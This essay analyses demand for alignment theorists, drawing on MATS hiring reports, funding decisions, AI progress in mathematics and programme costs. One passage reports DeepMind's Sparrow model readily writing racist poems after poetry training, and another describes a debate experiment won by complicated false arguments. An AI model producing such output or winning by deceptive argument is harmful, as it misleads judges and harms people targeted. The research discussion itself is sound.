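The shortage of supervisors that Teichman found in research for MATS in late 2025 also left employers unable to risk a hiring mistake, so they relied heavily on references from people they knew who had worked with the candidate. They gave these more weight than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references counted for little because, as one interviewee put it, every professor calls their students brilliant.

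In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Kidd said that the main question for a fast-growing organisation is whether a new person is good enough to justify the extra management. Kidd believed that one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 direct reports. A team like that wants newcomers who can soon manage others.

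Most of Teichman's technical organisations expected Connectors to gain value within two years, but weeks later Kidd predicted that Amplifiers would probably be the type most in demand within a year or two. Both predictions could be right, because demand for Connectors could rise a lot and still be low. Kidd said that "very few people want to hire ideas guys", and that the best Connectors usually already lead their own organisations.

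The reader who asked MATS about the accuracy of its 2024 report also worried that the expected jobs for Connectors and Amplifiers might never appear. Teichman hadn't checked the report, but had the impression that the three types still made sense and that employers' priorities were shifting. AI companies, for example, still wanted Iterators but now looked for ones who were partly Connectors or had exceptionally good judgement about what to study. Teichman called the predictions "directionally correct, but subject to change" and suggested looking again in two years.

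The 2024 report, however, offered little in the way of a checkable forecast. Yams and colleagues wrote that their interviewees' predictions about future needs did not consistently agree. The 2025 forecast about Connectors is more definite and should be checkable by the end of 2027.

### Why a new theorist is a bigger risk

When supervisors are scarce, the main cost of an unsuitable hire is the supervisor's time. Suppose a supervisor has room for one newcomer, a newcomer turns out to be suitable with probability p, and it takes T months to find out. The average time spent on unsuitable people before finding a suitable one is then

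W = T(1 − p)/p

If half of newcomers are suitable, an employer who needs three months to judge an experimenter loses, on average, three months on unsuitable people for each suitable one found. An employer who needs a year to judge a theorist loses a year. If only a quarter are suitable, the losses rise to nine months and three years. Both judging times are illustrative, but a year is reasonable for theory, given that Demski needed about that long for one incremental advance.

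Even inexperienced Iterators can help a team that has a large backlog of experiments. But according to yams and colleagues, Connectors often need a long time to absorb other people's ideas before they produce anything useful. Training many of them is expensive and yields few results in the meantime.

The work is also hard to judge. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Proving a theorem is crisp, while deciding what a paper implies is fuzzy. They argue that alignment research has unusually many fuzzy tasks because nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves. Researchers have to test substitutes, such as weaker models, and then judge what the results mean for the dangerous system.

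That argument applies to experimenters as well as theorists, but an employer can still hire an experimenter for the crisp part of the job, which is writing code that works and running experiments somebody else has chosen. A theorist's crisp task is proof, which is of little use to an employer who can't tell whether the theorem matters.

Employers also have quicker ways to compare experimenters. Yams and colleagues recommended looking at the number of papers, contributions to shared code and speed on coding tests. Most interviewees trusted only long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks, to identify a good Connector. A commenter objected that the measures for Iterators are easy to game and that good engineers aren't necessarily the fastest. The objection is fair, especially since MATS later found that coding scores barely correlated with mentors' ratings. Employers may therefore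 be too confident in how they judge experimenters, as well as too cautious about theorists.

Theorists have fewer useful references, which might otherwise make up for the lack of tests. A fellow in an empirical stream may have a mentor at Anthropic whom hiring managers elsewhere know. Many theorists come from mathematics or physics, and their referees are professors whose praise Teichman's interviewees would have discounted. After a fellowship, a theorist may have only one referee whose opinion counts.

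### Too few senior theorists

The shortage of supervisors is probably worse in theory than in the rest of the field. In the comments on *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, the LessWrong version of the 2024 report, Kidd wrote that agent foundations was particularly short of good mentors and invited experienced researchers to come forward. On The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd mentioned Shlegeris and Evan Hubinger as people who became Connectors without a PhD after years at MIRI. Few young theorists can follow that route now that MIRI has dropped most of its theory work.

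Resolution, a non-profit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, plans to combine theory, experiments and heavy use of AI. It hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time equivalents within two years and wants to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. At that size, even if only a third of its staff did theory, it would have at least as many theorists as ARC, CORAL, Orthogonal and Dovetail had full-time equivalents combined in 2025. However, some of its early growth will just move people between employers, because its founding team comes from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus.

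Even Resolution, a well-funded employer that wants theorists, has little to offer a typical fellow. It will hire experienced researchers "across a range of seniority", but it doesn't currently plan to take people who still need substantial mentoring. It acknowledges that this could reduce opportunities for them, and that recruiting the same people as other employers may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers.

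Grants could let young theorists work without an employer, but Kidd, who gives out grants through the funding platform Manifund, doubted in the 2024 discussion that this would be enough. Even with far more money to distribute, Kidd wasn't sure that unconditional stipends of one to three years would be a good idea for talented young researchers who had no mentor and no way of getting useful feedback.

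One commenter blamed funders' habits, arguing that funders mostly rely on people they trust, whose opinions reflect many small signals about which work matters. The commenter said that a newcomer who wants three years to think about an open problem gets little support, so few people try. Kidd suggested that a PhD could provide that freedom. The commenter replied that they knew of about a dozen professors on one list of possible supervisors, and that perhaps one or two of them would really support a student with no fixed plan.

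Funders also have little time. Zurek wrote in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that only a few dozen grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide, too few for the field's needs. A grantmaker with many applications to read can assess a project in a familiar agenda faster than a project that starts by redefining agency. This may partly explain the preference for existing agendas, though that preference may have weakened since 2024. In 2026, Kidd praised Coefficient Giving for recently backing a range of novel ideas, including the work of Principles of Intelligence, although Coefficient Giving also funds his organization, MATS.

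### Little use in products

AI companies have more money than non-profits, but much of their safety work has to improve a product. A theorem that holds only under assumptions no real network meets won't help an engineer with the next release. MATS found that these companies separate research from implementation, the work of building a safety method into a model without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. They tend to fill implementation jobs with their own engineers.

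Job adverts give a rough idea of what the companies want. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) examines adverts from the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Of the 645 from AI companies, 49% listed information security skills, 39% software engineering and 37% research, and some listed more than one. The board has no category for theory or mathematics, so these figures don't show how many of the research jobs would suit a theorist, but a theorist who knows nothing about security or software would be unsuitable for many of the others.

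Resolution concedes that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies build their most advanced models. It thinks this is partly because small groups can't afford the necessary engineering. It also says that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. Resolution has an interest in making that criticism because it is raising money to do things differently, but its admission about theory groups is credible because it doesn't flatter the field.

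### What AI mathematics does to demand

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he found it with Claude, the company's AI model. In March, a theory researcher answering *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* had still described AI help as mostly "Google Search Plus Plus" and thought that one leading coding tool had mediocre taste. The comparison to a search engine is now badly out of date, but the criticism of the tool's taste may still hold.

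Demand for junior theorists may fall because a senior theorist can now give an AI system much of the proof work they do, such as filling gaps in arguments, checking special cases and extending known results. Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC* that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work. ARC advertised for an "automation lead", an engineer who would build tools and help it automate its research as quickly as possible. It still planned another hiring round for researchers, so it evidently didn't expect AI to replace them all soon.

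Teichman's interviewees said that senior software engineers get much more out of AI coding tools than juniors do, because seniors notice when the code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and build on it until somebody has to rewrite it. If the same is true of theoretical research, a senior researcher may gain more from an hour with an AI system than from an hour with a fellow, and so have less reason to take the fellow on.

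Fellows may also face new competitors. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) reported that some mathematicians were leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and start-ups that specialise in AI for mathematics. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, the mathematician who began the discussion described colleagues who feared for their jobs and senior researchers who were joining AI companies without having thought about the risks. Commenters suggested ARC, Kosoy's agenda or Resolution as alternatives. Mathematicians who moved into theory would be strong competitors for junior posts, but once they had learned the field, they could also help meet its greatest need, which is for supervisors.

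The case for more demand for theorists starts from the fact that they are often still looking for the right statement to prove, whereas mathematicians already have a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which remains unproved. Resolution suggests that the hardest part of mathematics "may be choosing good definitions", and that AI systems do not yet match the best human researchers' judgement about which theorems to prove. It also predicts that theory will become more useful as AI produces more research, because even a rough proof can help researchers choose among many experimental directions.

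Christiano has a similar worry about AI judgement. He worries that AI systems' conceptual research may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term, which would make human attention even scarcer. AI can also take over work other than proof. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports success on ten problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, but warns that this may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Experimenters who work on well-defined problems may therefore lose as much of their advantage as theorists who prove well-defined theorems.

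AI help with proofs could soon make an advantage in proof alone count for less, and so change which theorists employers want. Demski says in the MATS requirements that an applicant's suitability is roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill. Suppose one applicant scores 8 for mathematics and 2 for philosophy, while another scores 3 and 5. The first is slightly ahead, by 16 to 15. If AI help raises both to 10 in mathematics, the second is far ahead, by 50 to 20. The example exaggerates the effect, because people need mathematical skill of their own to understand what an AI system has proved.

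Mathematicians' publications may not show how good they are at forming definitions, the work that would now be most valuable in alignment. Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that theorems and proofs were always a by-product of mathematics, whose real product is human understanding. Bessis writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that the profession gives "zero points" for definitions. If Bessis is right, young mathematicians have had little reason to practise forming them, and employers will find little evidence of this skill on their CVs.

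People may not keep this advantage for long. One mathematician in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* had used Claude and GPT to generate more than 100 pages of open problems in AI safety, in eight research agendas, though somebody still has to decide which problems are worth solving. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make most of the important fuzzy judgements in the early stages of automation. They also describe a later stage in which AI systems propose new research paradigms and people mainly evaluate the results, as a funding body would. Resolution intends to collect data from human experts so that models can develop better judgement.

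Good judgement may stay scarce for years, but most fellows don't have it yet. Resolution says people acquire it through long experience and intensive mentoring, and mentoring is what theory groups are least able to provide. AI could therefore increase demand for theory while reducing demand for junior theorists. This seems the most likely result over the next year or two, although ARC and Resolution described their plans before the Riemann proof and may have changed them since. Resolution has asked for ideas about creating postdoc-like positions for younger researchers with their own agendas, but it hasn't promised to fund any.

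## Whether weak hiring shows that theorists are not needed

The scarcity of theory jobs is weak evidence that AI safety needs few theorists, because openings mostly reflect how big each research area already is and what its funders believe. The scarcity is better evidence of whether a fellow will find work. Stronger reasons for training few theorists are that theory has progressed slowly, that it may not produce useful results before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives, and that AI systems can now do much of the proving.

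The argument from hiring to need goes roughly like this:

1. Programmes should train people for work that reduces the risk from AI.
2. Current jobs and grants are a fair guide to which work does that.
3. There are few jobs and grants for theorists.
4. So programmes should train few theorists.

Yams and colleagues did not put the argument this way in MATS's 2024 report, but one of them came close in the comments, calling job openings and grantmakers' preferences "a decent proxy for the gaps" in the field.

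Hardly anyone disputes that programmes should train people for useful work, though even useful work needs someone to pay for it. There are still few theory jobs, despite some growth in 2026. Most of the disagreement is about whether the availability of jobs and grants is evidence of which work is useful.

### The 2024 exchange

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, objected to the phrase "talent needs" in the comments on the LessWrong version of the report. He had taken it to mean what the world needs, not what employers want. He argued that new ideas outside the current paradigms would most directly help alignment, and that the field's money and attention discouraged newcomers from looking for them. If he is right, low demand for theorists can sustain itself, because funders then see few applicants worth backing.

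Kidd replied that the report described the job market and did not endorse it. Kidd said that telling newcomers theory jobs existed when they didn't would help nobody, and that anyone who disliked the situation could found an organisation, take on mentees or lobby funders. Kidd also disagreed about the merits, pointing to the research areas MATS had chosen to support. Joe Collman, another commenter, answered that those choices showed only what MATS preferred given its funding and other constraints.

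Collman then asked readers to imagine a field with 10,000 researchers in mechanistic interpretability and 10 in agent foundations. Nearly all the jobs, money and concrete project ideas would be in interpretability, and nearly all the researchers would probably call it the most promising area. Even if agent foundations grew by 50% in a year and interpretability by only 10%, agent foundations would add five posts and interpretability 1,000. Anyone who judged need by vacancies would send almost every newcomer into interpretability, regardless of how valuable each area was.

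The small area in the thought experiment may be small because earlier researchers tried it and made no progress, so the thought experiment doesn't show that the area deserves more people. MIRI's closure of its agent foundations team looks like evidence of that lack of progress, since MIRI's leaders knew the work well. But Benson-Tilsen's impression was that MIRI saw little hope in almost any existing alignment research. If so, the closure is also a reason to doubt experimental alignment research.

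A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version argued more modestly that if 100 people already work on interpretability, they have probably taken the easiest problems, so the next person adds less. One of the report's writers replied that the backlog of experiments was so large that each research agenda could probably absorb more than 100 Iterators if it had enough managers and money.

Kidd was right that newcomers need an honest account of the market. But MATS went beyond describing the market and decided to favour Iterators in its own selection. The best defence of that decision is that theorists without mentors, jobs or grants have little chance to mature. That would be true even if the world badly needed theory, so it justifies caution about training theorists but doesn't show that theory is unimportant.

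Existing organisations are also a poor guide to how many new ones the field needs. Jamie, a commenter on the Forum, compared asking organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A company that has one doesn't want another, but the economy may still need more founders. Yams and colleagues had deliberately said little about the people needed to start organisations. Those people matter because MATS alumni founded or lead three groups that have half of the full-time equivalents in theory, broadly defined. Still, few people who would like to run a company would be good at it, and a fellow who can prove theorems for ARC may have no agenda to build a group around.

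By late 2025, MATS distinguished more clearly between demand and value. Its interviewees still mostly wanted Iterators, but MATS wrote that training people to set research agendas might have higher expected value than training more people to work on existing ones.

### How one grant changed the market

In 2026 a single funder greatly increased the money available for theory. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Of the $160 million, $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and its need for computing power.

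Resolution has also set up an agent foundations team. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists five members: Gillen, Demski, Garrabrant, Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. These posts add to the dozen or so at ARC, MIRI and the other specialist groups, although Eisenstat may have moved from MIRI. Gillen plans to recruit more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later.

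Demski and Garrabrant had lost their posts at MIRI two years earlier, in 2024. Demski's research on trust continues in one of the new team's projects. The research did not become less useful when the post ended or more useful when the new team took it up in 2026, so jobs are a poor guide to whether theorists are needed.

A defender of the market could reply that theorists have recently become more productive. Resolution argues that AI models have only recently become able to make real progress on theory, so a theorist with a large computing budget can now do more than before. But a funder can change the market in six weeks, while a theorist takes years to train. If a programme sets its intake by this year's openings, the market may have changed by the time its fellows are ready.

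### The portfolio case for theory

Kidd has also made one of the better arguments for funding research that employers don't want. *Why I funded PIBBSS* (Kidd, 2024) explains a $25,000 donation to the programme, which mainly supported basic research. Some of this research had a low chance of paying off but could be critical if events went worse than Kidd expected, for instance if early AI systems could not help align their successors. It could also matter if there was more time than expected.

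Kidd thought PIBBSS could add more by supporting research that AI companies and MATS neglected, since they already covered much of the rest. Kidd didn't want the whole field to look like PIBBSS, though, and MATS's mix of about half basic and half applied research seemed better when each program was considered on its own.

A simple model shows what this implies about numbers. Let N be the number of researchers and T the number who are theorists. Suppose that every doubling of the theorists adds the same amount of value, and likewise for everyone else. Let a be the value of doubling the theorists as a share of the value of doubling both groups. Up to a constant, the total value is

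V = a ln T + (1 − a) ln(N − T)

Progress in this model is highest when theorists' share of technical staff, T/N, equals a, the weight on theory. McAleese counted 12 theorists among 604 technical staff, or 2%. That share is right if doubling the number of theorists would be worth about a forty-ninth as much as doubling everyone else. Someone who thinks theory matters more than that should want more theorists, even if they expect most progress to come from experiments. However, the model treats theorists as interchangeable. If progress depends on a few exceptional people, adding average ones will achieve much less than the formula implies.

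Kidd admitted not knowing how to evaluate such speculative research, and worried that PIBBSS was drifting towards mainstream interpretability. Nora Ammann, who had led PIBBSS until that June, replied that its first two years of research had been somewhat disappointing. She had seen many intriguing theories lead nowhere because nothing forced their creators to turn abstract ideas into testable predictions. She still wanted ambitious theory, but tied more closely to experiments, and favoured having about 10% to 15% of the cohort do empirical work.

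Adam Scholl, another commenter, doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon would have said their work depended on quick feedback from the systems of their day. Lucas Teixeira, PIBBSS's research director, thought that Carnot and Shannon must have benefited from the industrial advances around them. Carnot at least had working steam engines to think about, but nobody has a superintelligent system to study.

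Geoffrey Irving, who left AISI to co-found Resolution, gave 80,000 Hours an example of how theory and experiment can help each other. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested the debate method with people in place of AI systems. The debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who hadn't seen the problems. One winning strategy was to give a complicated false argument in which neither debater could find the mistake, so the honest debater could say only that something seemed wrong. Irving says that this failure is easy to model mathematically, but that nobody has a good solution.

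People found the problem by experiment, which supports Ammann. But today's models can debate for only a few turns before their accuracy drops sharply, so experiments on them can't show how a much stronger debater would behave. A theorist can write down a model of that debater and ask whether the method would still work.

Irving also described a disagreement that helps explain why companies hire few theorists. Around 2018, Irving and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, argued about what happens as models grow. Amodei expected a model trained on plenty of good behaviour to keep behaving well, but Irving thought this might not hold once models exceeded human ability. A few years later, Irving's colleagues at DeepMind had a model called Sparrow that mostly avoided racist statements when answering factual questions. After they trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

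Sparrow was a weak model by current standards, and Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, so the example doesn't settle the disagreement. But an employer that shares Amodei's optimism has little reason to hire theorists, so its lack of vacancies is not independent evidence that the optimism is justified.

### The case for few theorists

Some of the strongest doubts about training more theorists come from people who care about theory. By 2026, Benson-Tilsen had little hope of directing newcomers to the parts of the problem that matter. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, he estimated that three times as much alignment research as the past two decades produced would not come close to solving alignment. He would rather more people worked on increasing human intelligence. If he is right, larger theory cohorts would achieve little, even with jobs for every fellow.

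Another participant in that discussion thought that many alignment problems were either ill-defined or too hard. One example is how an agent should reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. No such situation exists to examine, so theorists have to decide which properties the reasoning should have before they try to prove anything about it. The commenter thought progress was possible, but only if theorists could make the problems precise while keeping them relevant to AI.

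Theory may also take too long to be useful. Gillen writes that agent foundations is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and considers delaying superintelligence a higher priority than technical research. But Gillen also expects most other AI safety work to be of little use in that case. A short deadline is a reason to prefer experimenters to theorists only if the experiments would produce useful results in time.

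In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) argued that even badly incomplete theory could be useful, because people could ask future AI systems to finish it. Without such a start, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about which research directions to pursue. Nikola Jurkovic replied that AI systems would pursue the theory only if the people or systems directing them thought it worthwhile, so theorists needed credibility with AI companies. John Wentworth disagreed, arguing that competition would keep models nearly as good as the best on public sale, and that theorists could use those themselves.

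Thane Ruthenis thought companies might stop selling their best models, for instance once the models became too useful for cyberattacks. Events have since moved in that direction. In June 2026, Resolution wrote that some of the most advanced models would not be widely available for significant periods, and that companies might share them only with groups that had invested heavily in security. A lone theorist with a half-finished agenda is therefore worse off than Wentworth expected.

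Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, agreed that a half-finished paper was probably better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines made long-term research about ten times less useful. Such research takes time away from work on current models or policy, and a flawed theory could mislead the AI systems that later rely on it. If that guess is right, long-term research could still have the benefit Nesov described, but there would be reason to prefer other work.

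AI may also leave human theorists with less to do. In spring 2026, Africa estimated that AI would automate well-defined theory 6 to 12 months later than experiments, so human researchers would remain essential to theory for longer. AI has since progressed faster in mathematics than that estimate suggested. In September, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) published a declaration in which 25 Fields Medal winners accepted that AI could solve major open problems in many fields. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) notes that AI had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis by December.

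AI is doing this kind of work for alignment too. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how a Resolution researcher used AI agents to formalise resolution of singularities, a theorem that singular learning theory relies on. The agents wrote about 600,000 lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The work took about a week and cost an estimated $135,000, roughly what MATS will pay seven fellows for 12 weeks in early 2027. But the researcher and the agents first drew up a 112-page plan that closely followed existing literature, so they already knew what to prove.

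Agent foundations often lacks such a plan. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* urged each theorist to prepare 100 to 1,000 questions for future AI provers. When a reader later asked to see the questions, the author replied that there were none yet because the language needed to ask them didn't exist. Fellows who could help develop that language would still be useful, but any who could only answer the questions would be competing with the provers.

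Braverman's essay is about deciding what is interesting, which people can keep for themselves in mathematics. Mathematicians can choose a subject because they like it, but alignment theorists can't rely on this in the same way, because a definition of trust has to describe real AI systems if it is to make them safer. If AI became better than people at finding such definitions, there would be little reason to prefer a person's. *Math after AI* (2026) warns that anyone who thinks AI is inherently incapable of posing problems or building theories is bound to be disappointed.

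### Facts and forecasts

Evidence could settle some of these disagreements. MATS could ask applicants which track they would choose if jobs in every track were equally secure, which would show how much the job market deters people from theory. Researchers could compare AI with human theorists by giving both the same vague problem and having specialists judge the resulting definitions blind. Teams that hire many Iterators could track whether each new one still adds as much as the last.

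Other disagreements depend on forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive and whether AI systems will keep behaving well after the jump in ability. Nobody can observe either before it is too late to train more theorists, so two people can agree on all the available evidence and still want different numbers of theorists.

Suppose that a, the value of doubling the number of theorists as a share of the value of doubling both groups, is 20% if there are decades left. Charbel-Raphaël's factor of ten reduces it to 2% if there are only a few years. Someone who puts the chance of having decades at 10% should then want 3.8% of researchers to be theorists, or 23 out of 604, and someone who puts it at 50% should want 11%, or 66. The 20% is invented, and a sceptic about theory would choose a much lower figure. But even someone who wants 66 theorists would gain little by training them if employers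 and funders would pay for only a dozen.

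## Whether the programmes should change size or focus

Programmes could probably help theorists most by spending some of the money for extra training places on posts that last several years. Paying one researcher for three years costs about as much as 10 to 14 theory fellowships. Admitting fewer theorists would leave fewer people disappointed, but it would create posts only if somebody spent the savings on them. MATS is expanding its fellowship and has also opened a residency that could give a few experienced theorists something close to a long-term post.

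The right change depends on whether theorists lack posts, skills or seniority.

| Change | Too few posts | Missing skills | Too few senior people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer theorists | Fewer candidates, no new posts | No | Worse in later years |
| Publish placement figures | Some applicants may choose other work | No | No |
| Longer residencies | A few more posts | Partly | Yes |
| Multi-year posts or PhDs | Yes | No | Yes, after several years |
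| Experimental training | Opens other jobs | Yes | No |
| Places tied to an employer | No new posts | Yes, for that employer | No |
| Junior assistants for established academics | No | No | Yes |
| Help for founders | Yes, if the organisation survives | No | No |

### Admitting fewer theorists, or warning them

MATS moved towards a smaller theory intake in 2024, when it decided to favour Iterators. The theory track may now be shrinking again, though perhaps not by design. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists six theory streams for January 2027, down from eight in autumn, while the empirical track has more than 30. Demski, who is now at Resolution, no longer has a stream on the list.

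If MATS halved a cohort of 36 theory fellows who all wanted theory posts, and employers had 3.7 openings a year, the number of candidates per opening would fall from 9.7 to 4.9. The odds would still be poor, but 18 people would avoid months of job hunting in a field with too few posts.

If MATS turned 18 people away, it would lose some of those most worth hiring, because it can't identify them from applications. Fewer theorists would also be ready if demand rose as suddenly as it did when Coefficient Giving funded Resolution.

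Programmes could instead keep their size and tell applicants the odds by publishing a theory placement rate beside general figures such as the 80% that MATS advertises. A reader asked for similar data in the comments on Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, a 2022 account of a short programme for people with new alignment ideas. The reader wanted to know whether anyone had statistics on programmes that train conceptual researchers. Adam Shimi, who had run Refine, knew of none but guessed that MATS might have some.

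Asking theory alumni about their jobs two years on might take a few days of staff time, but a single cohort would give an unreliable placement rate. If three of 25 theory fellows had paid theory posts, the rate would be 12%, but that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Programmes would need to combine several cohorts, and by then the older results would come from a different job market. A warning about the odds may also put off strong mathematicians, who often have good alternatives. Even so, fellows who know the odds can prepare for other work while they still have a mentor, and few of the other changes would be as easy to make.

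### Refine and the case for longer programmes

Shimi thought newcomers who trained under a specialist learned to see the problem as the specialist did, which made them less likely to find a different approach. Refine was meant to avoid this. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) describes the plan for five people to spend three months with Shimi as a generalist mentor, funded by the Long-Term Future Fund. They would begin with two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how to reason about alignment. For the next ten weeks they would propose ideas, discuss each idea's assumptions and weaknesses with Shimi, and then either develop the idea or write it up and move on.

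The programme aimed to produce researchers with "radically different" agendas, and Shimi scored it 0 out of 5 by that standard. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were close to existing approaches. A third was still developing an idea, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment.

Shimi mostly blamed the programme's design. Conjecture had advertised on effective altruism and rationalist websites and chat groups, so it attracted similar people and no linguists or sociologists. It also hadn't selected hard enough for people who could generate ideas, cope with independent work and learn from mistakes. With hindsight, Shimi would have started with a survey of existing research and exercises in finding holes in it. But Shimi planned no second cohort. MATS and PIBBSS were by then training conceptual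 researchers, and Shimi had come to think that creating new researchers left others to answer the hardest question, which was what would solve alignment.

In the 2024 discussion of MATS's hiring report, one commenter thought Shimi's standard was too harsh. They expected even a well-run programme to produce new directions very rarely and variations on existing approaches much more often. Another commenter would have asked established researchers whether participants seemed well on the way to promising new directions. If variations count, Refine succeeded with two of the five, or three if the unfinished idea worked out.

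Refine's participants also published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all five said the programme had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants understood the problem deeply, although others were critical. But two of the participants had already been closely involved with the field, so it is hard to say how much Refine contributed.

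Both commenters thought three months was much too short. One said it takes about ten times as long to get going on a new conceptual direction. The other warned that a longer programme would need a very good leader and enough flexibility not to hold participants back.

A seminar in 2026 removed the pressure for results without giving people much more time. AFFINE, which runs retreats on alignment theory, brought 30 people together for a month and told them it wouldn't judge them on output. At first they didn't believe this and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. Good mentors were scarce, so participants also taught one another, using an app to offer to explain topics they knew. A month after the seminar, they rated how strongly they would recommend it at 9.1 out of 10 on average, but AFFINE has no measure of whether they became better researchers. It hopes to run a longer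 fellowship, which would be a better test.

MATS has gone further with its new residency. According to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, the residency will take up to 30 people a year for 6 to 24 months and pay each of them $155,000 to $285,000 annually. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes the residency's three tracks. Bridge is for experienced people moving into AI safety, Anchor is for independent researchers who want one to two years on their own agenda, and Incubation is for people founding a new agenda or organisation.

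An Anchor place could suit a theorist well. If a third of the 30 places went to theorists on two-year terms, MATS would eventually support 20 at a time, more than the dozen full-time equivalents that McAleese counted. But MATS hasn't said how many theorists it will take. According to MATS's *How it works*, residents must submit evidence of progress to a panel about every 12 weeks, and its advisers can make recommendations about continued support. A theorist may have little to show after 12 weeks, so the reviews could bring back the pressure for quick results. If MATS can end funding after a weak review, even a two-year place may not be dependable enough to count as a long-term position.

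Few fellows could go straight from a fellowship to the residency, because MATS wants experienced researchers with a substantial body of work. Some younger theorists may still qualify, since MATS accepts a thesis as evidence from Anchor applicants and doesn't require publications.

### What three years' salary would buy

Donors could also pay directly for posts or PhDs that last several years. One suggestion in the 2024 discussion was to review a three-year post after the first year. Another was that funders of PhDs state in writing that academic success isn't the purpose of the money.

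The cost of a theory fellowship is uncertain. In late 2024, MATS said it could add fellows for $35,000 each. The programme then lasted about ten weeks, so at the same weekly rate, the 12 weeks of the next cohort would cost $42,000 per fellow. This may be too low, because the stipend and the $24,000 of computing power that MATS now offers come to $43,200 before housing and food. But a theorist may not use all the computing power.

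The average cost, including existing staff and offices, is probably higher. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research* records a two-year grant of $23.6 million from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, in May 2025. If MATS trained 200 fellows a year, the grant would come to about $59,000 per fellow. This figure is only a rough guide, because the wiki marks the entry as having failed a source check, and MATS has other donors and also funds extensions.

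A salary of $155,000 a year is reasonable for a researcher. It is the bottom of MATS's range for residents and close to the top of Timaeus's range of $80,000 to $160,000. The table adds 30% for benefits and employment taxes, a figure taken from the premium Timaeus pays contractors.

| Researcher's yearly salary | Cost of three years | Fellowships at $42,000 | Fellowships at $59,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
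| $80,000 | $312,000 | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| $155,000 | $604,500 | 14.4 | 10.2 |
| $285,000 | $1,111,500 | 26.5 | 18.8 |

At the middle salary, the two options buy a similar amount of research time. Fourteen fellows working for 12 weeks each put in 168 weeks, while one researcher puts in 156 over three years. But each person has to learn the problem first. If that takes four weeks, the fellows spend 56 weeks on it altogether, while the researcher spends four. The fellows also need at least 168 hours of mentors' time, at an hour a week each. The researcher can try a second idea if the first fails, which no fellow has time to do.

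The fellowships provide information about who is good at theory, but this is of little use if nobody can hire the best fellows. In the bell-curve example, the best three of 30 fellows were on average 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. If a programme admitted 15 instead, it would save $630,000, enough for one more three-year post. Employers could then hire the best four of 15, who would average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. If mentors' verdicts had a correlation of only 0.5 with true ability, the gap would be smaller, with averages of 0.8 for the three hires and 0.6 for the four.

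A larger cohort is the better choice if a few exceptional people make most of the progress, and an extra post is better if theorists mainly lack time. The extra post also needs a supervisor, unless the person hired can already work independently.

### Teaching theorists to run experiments

A theorist who can also run experiments can apply for many more jobs. The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 wanted fellows to practise on large shared codebases, where they would have to understand other people's code and coordinate changes to it. MATS's theory track already overlaps with its empirical one. Four of the six theory streams that MATS lists for January 2027 also appear under Empirical, while ARC's and Richard Ngo's appear only under Theory.

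The main drawback of engineering lessons is the time they would take from fellows, since three weeks of them would fill a quarter of a 12-week programme. The interviewees also expected AI to reduce demand for junior people to carry out technical work within two to five years. A course on writing training code could therefore prepare theorists for jobs that will soon be scarce. Teaching them to design an experiment that could prove a theory wrong would probably be more useful.

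Some theorists would object even to that. In *Agent foundations*, Altair writes that people sometimes take the field's lack of experiments as a sign that it is detached from reality, and describes the conversations that follow as "awkward and unsatisfying for both parties". Altair thinks agency doesn't depend on what an agent is made of, so researchers can study it without experimenting on any particular system. Fellows who agree may still want the training to prepare for another job, but they would have little reason to expect it to help much with their theoretical research.

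### Fellowships tied to an employer

ARC uses its MATS stream partly to find staff. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* lists as an essential requirement that applicants be potentially interested in joining ARC full time by September 2027. The stream gives ARC 12 weeks to see how fellows work on its problems, and fellows learn what the job is like. But ARC has five full-time researchers, so it can't take on many fellows, and the requirement doesn't commit it to hiring any.

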